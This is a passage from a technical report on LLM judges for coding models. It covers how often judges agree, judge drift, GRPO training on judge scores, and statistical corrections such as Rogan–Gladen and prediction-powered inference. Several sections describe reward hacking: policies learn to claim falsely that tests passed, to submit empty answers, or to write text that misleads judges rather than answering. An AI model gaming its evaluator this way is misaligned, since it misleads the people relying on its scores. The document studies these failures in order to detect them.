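If a score of 7 triggered a human review, GPT-5.5's scores would send both sessions to review and the Claude judges' scores would send neither. Sonnet 4.6 identified running the pipeline as a violation but discounted it because the bug fix was correct and nothing had broken. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each scored the two sessions equally, so no threshold would separate the sessions under either judge.

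These examples are more extreme than the overall results. Across all sessions, Opus 4.8's ranking correlated at 0.90 with the reference scores. A good ranking is enough to find the 50 worst sessions, but a fixed threshold also requires accurate scores. With extended reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 still ranked the sessions well (0.89 each), but their scores were off by about one point on average. Turning off reasoning hurt small judges much more, so a developer who changes this setting to save money may in effect be switching to a different judge.

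Judges from the same developer often made similar errors. The correlation between their errors reached 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 for the two GPT models in the table, but Gemini models did not show this pattern. Replacing one Claude judge with another may therefore leave many of the same sessions misjudged. Averaging scores from different developers' models worked better than running one model repeatedly.

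Language models produced the reference scores, so a judge could do well by sharing those models' biases. Apollo Research checked 100 of the scores by hand and agreed with 99.

### When a new judge changes the ranking

Sometimes a new judge changes which model comes first. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, tested whether models offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for. Three judges scored the same responses from seven models in 50 conversations. Four of the models were:

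| Model | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 63.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3% | 56.8% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7% | 53.4% | 59.1% |

GPT-5.5 leads by 7 points with a GPT judge but trails Qwen3.5-397B by 1 and 5 points with the other two judges. The small Qwen model drops from third to fifth out of seven. Each score has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so the true order is uncertain under any of the judges. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.35 to 0.46.

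One part of the benchmark covers offering further help after the user has finished a task. GPT-5.5 scored highest on it under all three judges, but its lead over the next model was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. This pattern is consistent with a judge favoring models from its own family, but the experiment doesn't rule out that GPT-5.4 uses different criteria to score responses.

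In other cases, two judges agree almost completely. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the small Qwen3.5-9B to talk to simulated dementia patients as a caregiver. A larger Qwen model and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 2,000 of its conversations and disagreed about safety in 47, with a kappa of 0.87. Most of the disagreements were about whether firm redirection amounted to coercion, and none were about physical danger or explicit abuse.

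The 2.4% disagreement rate is low partly because violations were rare. The kappa implies that each judge flagged about 10% of the conversations, or roughly 200. If the disagreements were evenly split, each judge would have rated about one in eight of the other's flagged conversations as safe. The experiment also covered only one policy, so it can't show whether changing the judge would change the ranking of several policies.

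One likely reason for the different outcomes is how clear-cut the criteria are. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) used the same two judges and the same instructions for three kinds of website. On Reddit tasks, where the judges mostly checked whether the agent had cited a decisive fact, their rankings of eight models had a correlation of 0.92. On shopping tasks, where the agent had to weigh options such as a refund or a ban, it was 0.62. (Both figures are the better of two runs, so typical agreement may be lower.)

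The effect of changing the judge also depends on how close the judged models are. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested coding agents on web applications, with a judge that operated each application in a browser. Replacing the default judge with any of three others reversed the order of only two or three pairs of agents, and the agents in each pair had scored within 0.015 of each other under the default judge. *GAUGE* (2026) found that judges' rankings of 25 customer-service agents correlated at 0.84 to 0.94 with rankings from an automatic check of the agents' results. But judges did poorly at ranking the top 11 agents, which were nearly equal, and newer, stronger judges did no better on those 11. A developer can therefore be more confident in a ranking of a small coder against a much stronger model than in a ranking of two versions of the same coder.

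Changing the judge can change the gaps between models even when the ranking stays the same. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), Sonnet 5.5 scored agents lower than GPT-5.5 did but ranked all three in the same order. On one measure of task completion, though, Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 shrank from 5.3 points to 2.1, while GLM-5.2's lead over Gemini 3.6 Flash grew from 1.6 to 5.1. A statement such as "the small model is within 3 points of the leader" could therefore depend on the judge.

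Agreement figures can also leave out the hardest cases. *Harness-IF* (2026) had a second judge reassess 200 verdicts on whether coding agents followed instructions. Only 116 could be compared, because in the rest at least one judge returned an error, lacked evidence or found that the instruction didn't apply.

### An old judge and newer policies

Keeping the same judge doesn't guarantee comparable scores, because its accuracy can change as the models it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The training answers came from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B, and the judges then assessed answers from newer, stronger models.

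All nine judges (three models, each trained with three methods) were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Stronger models' mistakes are generally harder to catch, so this drop alone doesn't show that the judges were out of date. But when tested on the same stronger models' answers, judges trained on such answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than those trained on the weaker models' answers, so outdated training data accounted for part of the drop.

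The updated judges still worked on older models' answers, with accuracy between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the original judges'. Most judges did worse on problems that weren't in their training data, in one case by 10 points. A developer who trains a cheap judge on one set of coding tasks should therefore retest it before using it on another.

A general-purpose judge such as Claude or GPT hasn't been trained on a particular policy's answers, but it can have a similar problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with test results for 35 coding agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each of the three judges in the main analysis made different errors on different agent versions. Failed patches from more capable agents were more likely to be approved, even after adjusting for the task.

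A newer policy's measured success rate can therefore rise even if its true success rate doesn't. In eight of Li's 60 comparisons between agent versions, a judge's scores indicated a clear improvement that the test results could not confirm.

Li therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates on current output from both versions instead of reusing rates from an earlier version. For a small coding model in training, that means adding rollouts from each new checkpoint to the anchors and rerunning their tests.

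## Using the judge's scores as a training reward

Developers also use a judge's scores to train the policy. The judge's errors then change how the policy behaves, as well as how good it appears to be.

### From a group of scores to an update

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Each step works like this:

1. The policy attempts the same task several times, often 8 or 16.
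2. The judge scores every rollout. If there is a rubric, the training program combines the judge's verdicts into one number, usually the weighted share of criteria that the rollout meets.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives each rollout's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages become less likely.

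Suppose four attempts at the login bug score 4, 5, 7 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the advantages are −1.3, −0.6, +0.6 and +1.3. Suppose also that the attempt scoring 7 repaired the shared function, while the one scoring 8 changed only the form but falsely claimed that every login route was safe. The update would then give the attempt with the false claim twice as much weight as the one with the real repair.

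The judge's severity has no effect here, because taking a point off all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged. Only the differences between rollouts of the same task matter. If the judge gives every rollout in a group the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group.

Scoring every rollout with a judge is expensive. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, needed about a million judge calls to train on 12,519 medical prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and five passes through the data. At the earlier estimate of 7 cents for GPT-4o to read one coding rollout, a million calls would cost about $70,000. Developers therefore often train with a cheap judge. Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for training and the stronger GPT-5.4 for evaluation.

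### Why the policy drifts toward the judge's errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + random error

Over thousands of rollouts, the judge's random errors mostly cancel, but a bias toward some feature, such as a confident summary, persists. Some rollouts have the feature by chance, the judge scores them higher, and the training update makes the feature more common in the next group.

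In this invented example, the tasks are too hard for the policy to improve on, so it solves 40% of them throughout. The judge accepts 95% of correct rollouts. It accepts 60% of incorrect rollouts if the summary claims that all tests passed, and 10% if it doesn't. Training makes the claim more common:

| Stage of training | Failed rollouts that make the claim | True success rate | Judge's TNR | Judged rate | Judged rate if the judge ignored the claim |
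|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Middle | 50% | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| End | 90% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The judged rate rises by 21 points although the policy solves no more tasks. The judge model and prompt are unchanged, but the judge's true-negative rate on this policy has fallen from 0.80 to 0.45.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of drift in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models from different developers then checked the training judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off.

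At each checkpoint, the researchers also looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o-mini. Under GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. (Some growth would be expected even without new exploits, because a policy that has stopped improving produces few real gains for the judge to credit.)

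Even after training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, judges that saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

The choice of judge also affects how much the policy really improves. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges and the same rubrics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, the trained policies scored between 34.5% and 40.6%, averaged over five training runs per judge. Some judges also made the policy much wordier. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the policy's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training.

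### Errors that slow learning and errors that cause collapse

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards from tests, answer checkers and judges. They conclude that how often errors occur matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

Random errors mostly slow learning. In theory, they multiply the training signal by Youden's *J*, just as they do the measured gap between two policies. The policy learns more slowly when *J* is small, learns nothing when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the theory doesn't hold for every model. Random errors can also lower the final result if training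 stops after a fixed number of steps.

The dangerous errors are wrong acceptances that the policy can trigger. When researchers altered a checker to accept any answer containing the word "python", the policy's true success rate ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with an accurate checker. In another experiment, without a planted flaw, an LLM judge sometimes accepted empty answers, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit nothing.

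A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of failures could therefore be worse for training than one that wrongly accepts 20%, if the 2% share a feature that the policy can easily reproduce. For this to happen, the policy must first produce the feature by chance often enough for training to reinforce it, and the judge must reward it reliably. In the experiment with the altered checker, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

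Other errors follow a pattern, but the policy cannot exploit them. For example, the weak tests in MBPP raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. Rejecting correct work mainly deprives the policy of useful examples.

### Why the judge's accuracy changes during training

The judge's accuracy can fall because the policy drifts toward the judge's blind spots, as in the invented example. It can also fall because an improving policy's mistakes become harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi's main evidence for this second effect compares two separate models, one weak and one strong, so they treat a similar change within one training run as a hypothesis. They recommend measuring the judge's error rates at both the start and the end of training.

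The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from a single training run.

The reliance on Qwen matters because Qwen models can improve even when the reward is meaningless. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark's questions. A Qwen coder that improves after training on a judge's scores may therefore not have learned anything from the judge. Training the same coder on random rewards would help to check this.

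### When a second judge makes the same mistake

Scoring a policy with a second judge doesn't always reveal that it has adapted to the judge used in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then used these judges to train other models on general requests rather than coding tasks.

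When policies were trained with small judges that gave scores without reasoning first, their scores from those judges rose almost to the maximum, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, GPT-OSS-120B gave the policies high scores too. But the researchers read the answers from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found them poor. The policy had learned to write text that misled judges instead of doing what the user asked.

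The advantage carried over to GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose the Llama policy's answers over those of a much stronger Gemini model about 90% of the time. Rewriting GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to warn against the tactic did not help. Policies based on two Qwen models scored much lower with GPT-4.1.

### Training coding agents

Gupta and Joshi write that there are no training studies of verification for long agent tasks, but two experiments with coding agents come close. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared two models they had trained to predict whether a coding rollout would pass its tests. The models were about equally good at picking the best of many rollouts, raising the agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other eventually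 made training collapse.

Picking the best rollout depends only on which one gets the top score, while training uses all the scores. The judge that failed had an AUROC 0.095 lower than the other judge's, so it was worse at separating successful rollouts from failed ones. Its scores were also poorly *calibrated*, meaning they didn't match the actual chance of success. With only two judges, it's unclear which weakness caused the collapse. A developer choosing a judge for training should at least check how it scores ordinary and failed rollouts, not only the ones it scores highest.

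In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B as coding agents to fix bugs, using tests to decide whether each attempt passed. If all eight attempts at a task fail, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. The researchers therefore had the current policy compare its own failed attempts in pairs and decide which had made more progress. While judging, the policy could see a correct fix that was hidden from it during the attempts.

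The comparisons changed a failed rollout's reward by at most 0.15, while a passing rollout received 1. The policy could therefore never get more reward from the judge's preference than from passing the tests. Ordinary self-preference wasn't a problem either, because every rollout in a comparison came from the same policy.

| SWE-bench Verified | Tests only | Tests and self-judging |
|---|---|---|
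| Qwen3-14B, 270 training steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 training steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 training steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

Random rewards of the same size gave the 14B model 30.9% after 270 steps, so the gain did not come simply from adding variation to the rewards. But the three evaluation runs behind each figure tested the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the training were repeated. The 1.1-point gain for the 32B model could easily be due to chance.

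Every ten training steps, Wu and colleagues had Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company, repeat 200 of the comparisons. Agreement, measured by an F1 score averaged over the two possible answers, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Later in training, it fell somewhat. The agent kept improving, so even a judge that often disagrees with a stronger model may provide a useful signal when tests limit its influence. But on tasks where every attempt fails, the self-judgments are the only signal, so nothing in the reward corrects them.

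### Traits passed through scores

A judge's scores can also carry preferences that have nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), two very small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the same model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal. The reward for each list was the probability the judge assigned to its text. The model being trained never received the judge's instructions or anything the judge wrote.

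For each test, Kim and Choi trained two copies of the policy with judges that preferred different animals, then measured whether the copies' own animal preferences moved apart in the direction of their judges'. They found transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of model, list type, animal pair and way of giving the judge its preference, and an 18th narrowly missed the statistical threshold. When they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores from the reward, the transfer disappeared.

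No combination showed statistically clear transfer when the judge came from the other model family. The result was the same with eight-billion-parameter judges, including one from the policy's own family. These judges' animal preferences did affect their scores, but they gave higher scores to different lists, and reinforcing those lists did not change the policy's own preference.

The effects were small. A typical effect changed the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7%, and the animals the policy named in its answers rarely changed measurably. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers shifted some of the Qwen policy's choices about how to describe itself by up to one percentage point.

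Kim and Choi found no transfer in pairings that resemble a large closed judge and a small coder from another company. This is mildly reassuring, although models from different companies can be more alike than expected if they share a teacher. The experiment also used text probabilities as rewards, and a judge that scores code against a rubric may behave differently.

### The allegation about Claude and DeepSeek

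Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against rubrics. Anthropic says that the accounts used were fraudulent and that it traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

Anthropic counts more than 150,000 exchanges in the alleged DeepSeek campaign, which also had other purposes, and doesn't say how many involved grading. Even if all of them did, they would equal only about 15% of the judge calls in Rezaei and colleagues' medical training run. Anthropic also doesn't identify any DeepSeek model that the grading helped to train. If the allegation is true, though, a developer who uses Claude to judge a DeepSeek model may be using the same judge whose scores served as that model's training reward.

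### Testing with another judge and with execution checks

Training reinforces whatever raises the judge's score, including outputs that the judge mistakenly scores too high. A high score from that judge is therefore weak evidence that the policy has improved. A judge from another developer is less likely to make all of the same mistakes. In the invented example, a judge that ignored the claims about tests would have given a score of 0.44 throughout.

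*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this idea to monitor training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another family score the same answers to new prompts. If one judge is more lenient by a fixed amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a growing gap suggests the policy is adapting to the training judge.

With accept-or-reject verdicts, the gap can also change because the policy has really improved. Even with constant error rates, the success rates measured by the lenient and strict judges from the earlier examples would differ by 23 points for a policy that solves 20% of its tasks and by 19 points for one that solves 60%. Small changes in the gap are therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also knows the true success rate.

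Execution checks can supply it, and they also catch failures that several judges miss. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 421 short Python problems, along with two versions trained further, one with rewards from the larger Qwen2.5-72B as a judge and the other with rewards from tests. In a repeat of an earlier evaluation, about two-thirds of the trained versions' answers were not valid Python, usually because of a misplaced bracket. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 61% of the invalid answers from the version it had helped to train.

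| Share of problems with at least one success in 128 attempts | Original model | Trained on the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| According to the judge | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| According to the judge, counting only valid Python | 97.2% | 66.5% |
| According to the tests | 44.2% | 28.3% |

Allowing 128 attempts helped hide the damage, because a single wrong acceptance made a problem count as solved. With only one attempt, the judge scored the trained version 16 points below the original.

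Fetanat could not determine what caused the damage. It affected the version trained on tests almost as much, and both versions had produced valid code in the earlier evaluation, so the cause could be a fault in the saved files or in how they were loaded. The result is therefore not evidence that training on a judge's scores ruins code. It does show that a judge's score may change little when the code stops working. Checking whether Python can parse an answer takes very little compute.

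The tests in this final check should differ from any used in training, because a policy can also learn to exploit weak tests, as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did in the cheating experiment described earlier. Developers can then read the rollouts that the training judge accepts but the new tests reject. If many of them share a phrase, a format or a type of claim, the policy probably learned it because the judge rewarded it.

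## Correcting and reporting judged scores

A developer who knows a judge's error rates on a policy can work backwards from the judged rate to the true success rate. Solving the earlier formula for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*p* = (*q* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The lenient judge from the earlier examples had a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.70, and reported 0.56. The correction gives 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40, which is the true rate. The numerator removes the 30% that this judge would accept even from a policy that always failed. Dividing by Youden's *J* then undoes the shrinking of differences. (If *q* happens to fall below 1 − TNR, the result is negative and researchers usually report zero.)

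### Error rates borrowed from another policy

Suppose the developer had measured the TNR on a different policy, whose failures were easier to catch, and found 0.90. The correction would then give 0.46 / 0.85 = 0.54, removing only 2 of the 16 points of error.

Borrowed rates are a bigger problem when comparing two policies. If both corrections use the same TPR and TNR, the corrected gap is the judged gap divided by *J*, so a judged gap in the wrong direction stays in the wrong direction and gets bigger.

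This happened in Fiedler's biology test, where Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen but Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead because *J* on Gemma's answers was only 0.09.

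Fiedler suggests checking whether *J* differs between the policies before sharing error rates. That check would have caught the biology problem, but passing it doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, though the two models were practically tied.

### How many labels the correction needs

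Dividing by *J* also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 rollouts, a judged rate of 0.56 has a margin of error of 3.1 points. Even if the developer knew the lenient judge's error rates exactly, the corrected rate would have a margin of 4.7 points. With a *J* of 0.22, which GPT-4-turbo had on Java functions, the margin would be about 14 points.

In practice the developer has to estimate the error rates from rollouts with trusted labels, which adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

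[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *p*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of judged rollouts, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct rollouts with trusted labels. With 100 of each, the lenient judge's corrected rate has a margin of 9.9 points. Judging an unlimited number of extra rollouts would only reduce this to 8.7, so beyond a certain point the developer needs more labels.

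Lee and colleagues mention about 200 labels as enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected rate in their example is zero, and they cut off the half of the interval that falls below zero. An interval that narrow for the lenient judge at *p* = 0.40 would take about 600 labels. The developer can narrow the interval by labelling more of whichever kind of rollout contributes most to the uncertainty. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, this means labelling about two incorrect rollouts for every correct one here, which would make the interval roughly 10% narrower.

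### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures the judge's average error directly and doesn't need a TPR or TNR. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. For a judged policy, the developer gets trusted labels for a small random sample of its rollouts and calculates

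*p* = share accepted among unlabelled rollouts + (share correct − share accepted) among labelled rollouts

Suppose the judge accepts 56% of 1,000 unlabelled rollouts. In a labelled sample of 100, 43 are correct and the judge accepts 58. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is 15 points above the true pass rate, so the corrected estimate of the model's pass rate is 0.56 − 0.15 = 0.41.

A bad judge can make this estimate noisier than the labels alone. A later version called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

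*p* = share correct among labelled + λ × (share accepted among unlabelled − share accepted among labelled)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels. For the lenient judge, the best λ is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 0.42.

The following margins of error assume a true success rate of 0.40, 1,000 judged rollouts, and 100 randomly chosen rollouts with labels:

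| Method | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±9.6 points | ±9.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±12.4 points | ±8.9 points |
| PPI | ±8.7 points | ±7.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.6 points | ±6.5 points |

With the lenient judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge and estimating *p* from the labels alone. The correction uses the labels only to estimate error rates, although the share of correct rollouts in a random sample is itself an estimate of *p*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues also found that, for seven judges of chatbot answers, using only the human labels gave a smaller variance than their correction, though the correction did better on an easier benchmark.

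The Rogan–Gladen correction can work better than PPI when the labelled rollouts aren't typical. Suppose the labels come from easier tasks, on which the policy succeeds 60% of the time. The lenient judge overstates that rate by only 9 points, so PPI would give 0.47 for the main set when the truth is 0.40. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 0.40, provided the judge's error rates were the same on both sets. That assumption is doubtful here because Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognise correct answers more reliably on easier problems. Drawing the labelled rollouts at random from the main set avoids the problem for both methods. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of PPI assume a fixed sampling scheme, so developers who use incoming results to decide which rollouts to label need a modified method.

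In Fiedler's tests, PPI++ did best overall. In mathematics it put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and the true lead of 4.8 was outside its interval of 5.9 to 23.7. No method was reliable with such a poor judge.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that a judge can save. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then no unbiased method can make *n* labels worth more than

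*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

however many rollouts the judge reads. For the lenient judge, 100 labels are worth at most 170. For the strict judge, they are worth at most 246.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that the saving can't exceed a factor of two when the judge is correct no more often than the policy succeeds. This limit usually doesn't apply to a strong judge of a small coder, since even the lenient judge is correct 80% of the time and the policy succeeds only 40% of the time. But the savings may still be modest. On multiple-choice questions with yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer saved more labels than using a plain verdict, which is a good reason to keep graded scores.

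High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a judge reduces the number of labels needed. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time and a judge accepts a random 10% of its rollouts, the judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time, and the judged rate is exactly right. But the verdicts contain no information about which rollouts work, so the developer would need as many labels as without the judge.

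A judge also saves few human labels when the question is a matter of taste. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68% of chat comparisons. If wins and errors were evenly split, combining 100 human labels with the judge's labels would give about the same precision as 116 human labels alone.

### Where to get trusted labels for code

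The pass rate is enough if every task has trustworthy tests and the developer only wants to know whether the code works. Correcting the judge's scores is useful when only some tasks have good tests, or when "correct" includes things that only an expert can assess.

| Source of labels | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Execution checks | Faults that no test covers, passes obtained by cheating, correct code that a faulty test rejects |
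| Expert review | Faults that appear only when the code runs, and details buried in a long rollout |
| Both | Faults that appear only in conditions neither the tests nor the expert considered |

In the login example, a judge that detected the hole in the mobile app would count as wrong if the labels came from the two tests. The correction would then estimate how often the policy passes those tests, which wasn't what the developer wanted to know.

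Incorrect labels can distort the correction considerably. In the November 2026 experiment on code review, the newer judges appeared to reject 14.9% of correct programs under the original labels but 3.7% after the last round of label corrections. With a TNR of 0.99, a judged rate of 0.40 would be corrected to 0.46 using the first figure and 0.41 using the second.

Expert review is slow, at about two hours for a SWE-bench run, and experts disagree. Developers sometimes supplement expert labels with labels from a model that imitates the experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality examples, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model.

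A sensible way to label the sample is to run strengthened tests on every rollout in it, then have an expert read all the rollouts that pass and at least some that fail. The expert should see the test output but not the judge's verdict, which could influence the label.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, studied how to ration resource-intensive checks. If the score from a lighter check gives the true probability that an answer is correct, the best policy is to accept answers that score above one threshold, reject those below a lower one, and send the rest to the resource-intensive check. Their algorithm also sends a few randomly chosen answers from outside the middle range to that check, to find wrong acceptances and rejections. They tested it on mathematics and puzzles, not code.

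Selecting mostly borderline rollouts is a good way to decide which patches an expert should read before release. But because the resulting labels overrepresent those rollouts, putting them straight into the PPI formula would give a biased success rate. A developer who wants to use the labels for both purposes has to record each rollout's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

### Panels of judges

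Evaluators often add judges instead of collecting labels. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a test of this at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all the feedback. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

| Method | Largest error in a model's estimated success rate |
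|---|---|
| Before combining judges | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 points |
| Rejection if at least 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8 points |
| Regression using human labels | 1.2 points |

The majority vote fails because most judges make the same kind of mistake, which is accepting invalid feedback. If 14 judges each independently rejected 25% of invalid feedback, a majority vote would reject only about 1% of it, while a threshold of four rejections would catch 48%.

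The four-vote rule suits judges that accept too many programs, but it would be a bad choice for judges that reject too many. GPT-6 Luna rejected about a quarter of correct programs in the code-review experiment. With 14 independent judges that each had that error rate, the rule would reject nearly half of the correct programs.

The regression estimates each judge's TPR and TNR from human labels on five models' feedback, then applies those rates to another model. It's impressive that this worked, given how badly shared error rates failed in Fiedler's biology test. But AICET had human labels for only six models, which leaves little data for testing the correction. The labels for five of them took about 200 hours of work.

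Larger panels can also be confidently wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that majority votes were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks, none of them about code. A panel of 17 judges got 23% of multiple-choice questions wrong. If judges were trained on similar data, their agreement may reflect a shared bias. A panel may also favour the policy if one of the judges is a related model.

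Ba and colleagues propose a risk score for each item that needs no labels. It rises when:

- the panel is split or unsure;
- a judge is unsure, or its confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers would predict;
- verdicts change when the answers swap places or the rubric changes.

On the multiple-choice questions, the majority was wrong on 23% overall, but on only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. A simpler measure of uncertainty provided most of that benefit, lowering the error to 8%. On LLMBar, the set of misleading pairs, the majority was still wrong on 24% of the low-risk half.

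The risk score can therefore help decide which rollouts a person should read first. It can't show that the verdicts on the rest are correct, because a mistake that every judge makes confidently under every wording would get a low score. Computing it also requires the probabilities behind each verdict, which some closed-model providers don't supply.

### Adjusting the scores or the prompt

For graded scores, a developer can use labelled rollouts to convert each raw score into the average true score of the rollouts that received it. *Monotone* recalibration adds the requirement that raising the raw score never lowers the converted score. It can correct a judge that is too lenient or that bunches its scores together, but, like converting scores between judges, it can't correct a judge that ranks rollouts in the wrong order.

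The benefit of recalibrating a judge may not carry over to other kinds of tasks. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) recalibrated a judge of online-shopping agents on clothing tasks. On other clothing tasks, the judge's average error fell from 0.158 to 0.149, on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks involving other products, it barely changed, from 0.225 to 0.223.

Some corrections adjust for a feature that judges are known to favor, such as length. This helps only if the feature isn't a real sign of quality. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), adjusting for length helped on LLMBar. On a set where the better answers really were longer, the method found 58% of the top two answers without the adjustment and 52% with it. Before adjusting a coding judge's scores for comments, a developer should check whether commented code passes its tests more often than uncommented code.

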